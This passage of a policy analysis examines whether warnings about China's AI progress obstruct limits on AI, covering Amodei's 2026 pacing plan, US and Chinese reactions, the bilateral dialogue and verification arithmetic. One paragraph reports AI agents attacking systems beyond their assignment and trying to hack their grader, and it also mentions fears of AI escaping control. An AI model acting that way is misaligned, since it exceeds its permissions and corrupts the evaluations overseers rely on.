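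But in the model, chance decides who leads. A real country has to win its lead, and may cut corners or provoke its rival to speed up in the process. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use a lead to improve safety, since they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Their doubt about Washington is the more damaging objection, because the safety argument for a lead fails if the leader never intends to use it for safety.

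An opinion article in The Washington Times argues more simply that, with China three to six months behind, American hesitation gives China a strategic advantage. In the model, this is right about who would win, because a leader who takes more precautions than its lead allows will lose to a laggard who is watching it, and a small lead allows very few. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can reply that the laggard may hold back too, but someone who expects Beijing to press on regardless has no reason to accept that.

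### War games and survey experiments

Experiments could test how people react to news about a rival, but few have done so directly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which participants played states and AI companies. In most of them, states raced through companies, and cooperation proved hard. This shows that a race can develop easily among people given those roles. To find out whether a warning causes a race, organisers would have to run the same game with different intelligence briefings, and no published game seems to have done this.

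The closest thing to a direct test is a survey experiment from 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All the participants, who were Americans, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles:

- a security official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war
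- the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant making some sacrifices.

The article about staying ahead changed little. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the Hawking article had no clear effect, so it is hard to say what caused the reduction. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of talking about a race, because even the people who read no article had just read that a race was beginning.

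Many participants agreed with both policies, and agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other (the correlation was −0.05). Later polls show a similar mixture. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10. Yet according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A rival seems to affect opinion more when the subject is weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed developing AI weapons (48 percent) than supported it (39 percent), until the question supposed that another country was already working on them.

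*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* also provides some evidence. In its experiment, researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions, and the reminders made people more willing to share their data. Privacy is not the same as AI safety, but in this case talk of rivalry made people less protective of something they would normally guard.

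None of these studies involved the people who decide how long to test a model before releasing it. A better experiment, which no one seems to have published, would give lab managers or officials different estimates of a rival's lag and ask how much testing they would require.

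## The 2026 proposals to slow AI and the objection that China would win

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on whether warnings about China prevent limits on AI comes from real disputes. The largest began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down, but opponents of regulation had already been citing China for years.

### Advertisements, a veto and a super PAC

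In 2022 Congress was considering bills to stop the largest technology companies from favouring their own products. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group, ran advertisements warning that such laws would weaken American companies and help China. In May, The Washington Post reported that Facebook had given the group $4 million in its first year.

The argument entered the debate over AI safety in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue them if the model did catastrophic harm. In a letter to the bill's author, OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, citing the bill's effects on American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that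 September, saying that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and he did not mention China.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In the meantime DeepSeek had released R1, and warnings about China had become much stronger. California's record is therefore weak evidence that the China argument stops regulation.

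In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million and promised, among other things, to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

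These records show who paid and what the advertisements, letters and announcements said, but not that the donors thought the warning was false. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI one worth $249 million, in the years when both were citing China to the Pentagon, but a company can profit from a warning and also believe it. A company would better show its sincerity by acting on the warning when that was expensive, for example by paying for strong security against Chinese spies.

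Amodei once accepted the argument. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that people who had opposed American AI legislation on the grounds that China would "just jump ahead" were "absolutely correct". He was already looking for a way to "do both", limiting the risks without losing to China.

### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei published his plan on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for it. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in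 a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but he now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Governments would help, since some such agreements raise legal problems. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

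Amodei argued that in the second step, democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed down more, those projects could pull ahead. The projects would then run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and even if nothing went wrong, they could "militarily dominate democracies". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage.

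Amodei therefore also wanted a longer lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

Some arithmetic shows how much the plan depends on those controls. Suppose that American labs are *L* months ahead and that labs in both countries now advance at the same speed. The Americans then slow to a fraction *r* of that speed while the Chinese carry on as before. The Chinese draw level after

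*L* / (1 − *r*) months

If American labs had a lead of eight months and worked at three-quarters speed, China would catch up in 8 / 0.25 = 32 months. The American labs would make 24 months' worth of progress in that time, gaining eight months for safety work. A gentler slowdown could last longer before China caught up, but the time gained would still equal the lead.

In public tests in 2026, American models led Chinese ones by roughly three to eight months. Unreleased American models may make the lead somewhat longer, but Amodei's extra year or two would probably still require an even longer lead, slower progress in China, or China's agreement.

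An American slowdown might also slow China. *America First*, an essay on Substack, argues that coordination among American labs would probably hold back open models elsewhere too, if those models owe much of their progress to American ones. If Chinese progress slowed by half as much as American progress, the gap would close half as fast and the time gained would double to 2*L*, so a lead of eight months would give 16 months. Nobody knows the right fraction, and the essay presents its argument as speculation. But if distillation is as important to Chinese labs as US agencies said in September, American labs could slow down with much less risk of being overtaken.

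The same essay suggests that labs could release new capabilities more slowly without greatly slowing their private work. That would preserve the American lead but do little about Amodei's first worry, about AI building its successors inside the labs.

### The November proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced models. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic itself would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks.

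The China objection applies to some of these principles much more than to others. A company can keep working while it assesses risks and admits evaluators. But a 90-day wait is almost as long as the 93 days by which the best open Chinese model trailed the best American ones in early December.

Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise seems to conflict with his argument about China, since Chinese projects would presumably continue, unless an AI that nobody can control would be no use to Beijing either.

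### How Washington answered

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) takes both remarks from Reuters. Both men's views on China were close to Amodei's. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and his essay named Bessent and agreed with him that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

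President Trump posted about AI repeatedly that week. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised his instincts on who should win. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the heads of six AI companies met Trump at the White House on 29 September and signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei noted in November that the accord recommended steps similar to outside evaluation. The White House had accepted some of the checks in Amodei's plan without the slowdown.

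Other critics raised objections that had little to do with China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November proposals as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase means that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both welcomed the September essay.

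In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to go public, and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. A company in that position might want everyone to slow down while it is ahead, but it would also lose revenue by delaying its own models.

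### How Beijing answered

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

Global Times gathered more specific objections from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, said that Amodei was trying to restrict China's chips, computing power and models while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. That is a fair description of the plan and a serious problem for its third step, because Beijing would have to agree to slow down while behind and accept controls meant to keep it there. It might still agree if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than being second.

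In Qi's article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down", since each wants only the others to. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small counterexample. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". This repeats the charge of mirror imaging, but it doesn't show how China would behave if it were ahead.

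Global Times also used a gap narrative. Qi cites a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models as a reason for American anxiety, and concludes that both American camps want to contain China. Within a few days, Amodei had used the claim that China was close to argue for tighter chip controls and a careful slowdown, Johnson had used it to argue against stopping, and Global Times had used it to argue for distrusting them both.

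Anthropic had written in May that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. Readers who think AI development is safe will take that as advice to go faster, while those who think it is dangerous may, like Amodei, take it as advice to protect the lead and use part of it for safety. The warning doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about how dangerous AI is.

Bauschard questions the warning itself, asking what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. The best model in September might not be the best in October, and drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews. By available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. Bauschard also argues that it is contradictory to fear that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. Amodei can reply that he presented these as alternatives, since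 Chinese projects would either fail to control their AI or succeed and gain military power. It is harder to answer Bauschard's point that a longer American lead, which Amodei wants for safety, could provoke China. A March 2025 report by FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

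### Three summits

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit produced the first published agreement on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' negotiators discussed AI during their trade talks the weekend before that summit. Bessent focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

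The two governments published almost the same text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views" on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House used Trump's term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI". The Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to the "next round", which suggests that officials counted their earlier conversations as the first round.

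Neither text sets any limits. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would have to tell each other. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control.

China then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But within about a week of the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

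On 11 November Bessent said that the two countries had launched the dialogue, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that the talks began on time, though a launch can be anything from an announcement to a full meeting of delegations. Eight days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and spoke of joint guardrails for AI. That went further than his position in early October, but the remark was not binding, and as of early December neither government was known to have committed to a limit on AI.

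### Do the warnings block limits?

Johnson cited China when he rejected a moratorium, but he also thought that companies could regulate themselves, and that belief would probably have led him to the same answer. It is therefore hard to tell whether the warning about China affected his decision. It is even harder to tell with Trump, because a president who does not think AI threatens humanity has little reason to slow it down, with or without a Chinese rival.

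Amodei is a better test of the warning's effect. He thinks AI is dangerous and wants to slow it down, but he limits the slowdown because of China. The warning clearly changes how long a slowdown he would accept. If he thought Chinese labs were three years behind, his rule would allow a three-year slowdown.

There is less evidence from the Chinese side. The most direct is still a complaint Samm Sacks heard from one person in Shanghai, that American talk of dominance hurt Chinese advocates of guardrails. But by the end of 2026, Beijing had agreed to a dialogue and the Party's journal had warned about risks to human survival. Talk of dominance may have weakened those advocates for a while, but it did not silence them.

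The order of events in 2026 counts against the idea that warnings prevent talks.

| 2026 | Warnings and objections | Talks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| June | Bessent calls China getting ahead the "biggest risk" | – |
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of mass distillation | – |
| 12 September | Amodei warns of Chinese military dominance | Amodei proposes pacing |
| 15 September | Johnson rejects a moratorium | – |
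| 25 September | – | White House announces a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 29 September | – | Six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 2 October | The Star reports that Trump rejects work with China on AI safety | – |
| 11 November | – | Bessent says the dialogue has been launched |
| Early December | – | Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models |

Bessent gave one of the loudest warnings and then negotiated the incident channel himself, which shows that a government can warn about a rival while exchanging views with it. But talking requires a government to give up very little, so this leaves open whether the same government would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

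Fear can also lead to agreements. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow with the prospect of a war neither wanted. They set up their hotline eight months later, in June 1963, and signed the partial test ban that August. Fear of a shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but they have reason to hurry if each fears the other will get ahead. The incident channel addresses only the shared danger. Amodei's essay expresses both fears, which may be why readers took such different advice from it.

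The United States was also moving towards domestic limits on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The White House had also given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

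Congress had not passed any of these bills, and the China argument could still defeat them. But they show which limits can advance while officials warn about China. Washington was fairly open to testing, audits and approval before release, which need not slow research much. It was much less open to deliberately slowing progress, the part of Amodei's plan to which the China objection applies.

If the United States limits only itself, China may overtake it, but under an agreement where both countries keep to the same limit, neither gets ahead through the other's restraint. A warning that China is close then becomes a reason to seek an agreement, because there would be little point in binding a rival that was ten years behind. The objection becomes that China would cheat, and the answer to that depends on how well compliance can be verified.

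### What inspectors would have to see

A country can sign an agreement with a rival it thinks may cheat, as long as it would discover the cheating in time to respond. Nuclear inspectors work on this principle, trying to detect missing material before anyone could make it into a bomb.

For AI, the time available depends on how quickly a secret project could gain a decisive advantage. Suppose that it would need 12 months, and that the honest side would need three months to restart its own work. Inspectors then have nine months to find the project. If they have a 20 percent chance of noticing it in any month, the chance that they miss it for all nine is

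*0.8⁹ = 0.13*

or 13 percent. With a 10 percent chance each month, they would miss it 39 percent of the time. These figures treat each month as a fresh opportunity, which is optimistic, because a project hidden well enough to escape notice in January may be just as well hidden in February.

Inspectors would first need to know where the large stocks of advanced chips were. Satellites can find big data centres but can't see what the chips inside are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the recorded data and settings produced those weights. They would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up an undeclared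 stock and train a second model on it.

Amodei's speed limits would need more than this because they target AI that improves AI. Much of that work consists of software agents writing code and running small experiments, and may never involve one enormous training run. An evaluator inside the company could notice such work. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

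But a bank supervisor works for the bank's own government. Evaluators sent by Washington to DeepSeek, or by Beijing to Anthropic, would see techniques the companies want to protect. American officials already accuse Chinese labs of copying, and China accuses the CIA of spying on its companies. Using evaluators from neutral countries, and letting them report only on agreed questions, would make inspections easier to accept but would not remove the risk. So the first of Amodei's steps could work well inside the United States but be very hard to extend to China.

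Chip controls could make verification easier by reducing the number of advanced chips in China that inspectors have to find. But they could also make it harder, because they encourage smuggling and domestic production, and American officials know much less about chips obtained in those ways than about chips that Nvidia sells openly. If the US government allowed sales, it could require that the chips keep the records Shavit describes. Amodei wants both a ban on sales and an eventual agreement, so he would have to show that inspectors could do their work without the information that legal sales could provide.

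The new dialogue could begin with a smaller step, in which American and Chinese testers give the same model the same hacking tests and compare their results. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured the same nuclear explosions together. Americans can already test the Chinese models that anyone can download, but the Chinese can't test restricted American models such as Claude Mythos Preview, so Beijing would learn more than Washington from a joint test. Washington might therefore find it useful to offer one in exchange for access to models that Chinese labs have not released.

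Exaggerated warnings would make an agreement harder to verify, even if everyone negotiated in good faith. Suppose a secret project really needs 12 months, but officials insist China is so close that it would need only six. After allowing three months to restart, they would think inspectors had three months instead of nine, and that a 20 percent monthly chance of detection would miss the project 51 percent of the time. To reduce that to 13 percent, they would demand a 49 percent monthly chance of detection. That would require far more visits, which Beijing might well refuse. Inflated estimates of hidden tests similarly raised Washington's demands during the test ban talks. The opposite mistake is just as serious. If a cheater needed only six months and the negotiators had assumed 12, inspectors would be too late about half the time.
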